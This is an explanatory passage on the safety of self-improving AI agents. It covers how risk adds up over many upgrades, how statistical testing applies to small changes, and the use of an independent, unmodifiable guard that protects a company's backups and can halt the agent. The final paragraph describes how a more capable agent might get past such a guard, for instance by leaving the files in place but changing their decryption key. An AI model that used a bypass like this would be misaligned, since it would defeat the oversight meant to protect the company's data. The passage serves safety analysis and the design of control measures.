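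Running many copies helps only with defects that strike at random, and only if the simulator produces the conditions that trigger them.

Small changes are easier to review and undo, but splitting an upgrade into small changes doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. If the agent splits an upgrade with a 10% chance of a defect into 100 changes with a 0.1% chance each, the chance of at least one defect is still about 9.5%. It is also very hard to test whether a small change is an improvement. If the agent splits a one-point gain into 100 equal steps, the formula for Statistical Gödel Machines requires 10,000 times as many trials for each step, or about 3.7 billion at the tenth test. The agent would do better to review the changes one at a time and test them together.

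An independent monitor helps most by keeping risk from accumulating. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the guard on the company's backups is imperfect. If it is perfect, no upgrade can make the agent delete the last good copy of a file. The total risk of that failure over 1,000 upgrades is therefore at most 1%, and the company doesn't have to show that each upgrade's risk is below 10⁻⁵. As with Yudkowsky's axioms, the company takes one risk that all the upgrades share, rather than a new risk with each upgrade. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for self-improving agents, in which an unmodifiable part can evaluate the rest of the agent and halt it.

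The guard protects only against failures it can recognise, and only while the agent can't change or bypass it. A more capable version of the agent may find a method that the guard's designers didn't consider, as the evolutionary algorithm did when it built a radio. For example, the agent might leave every file in place but change their decryption key. The company should therefore re-examine the guard whenever an upgrade gives the agent a new way to affect the files.
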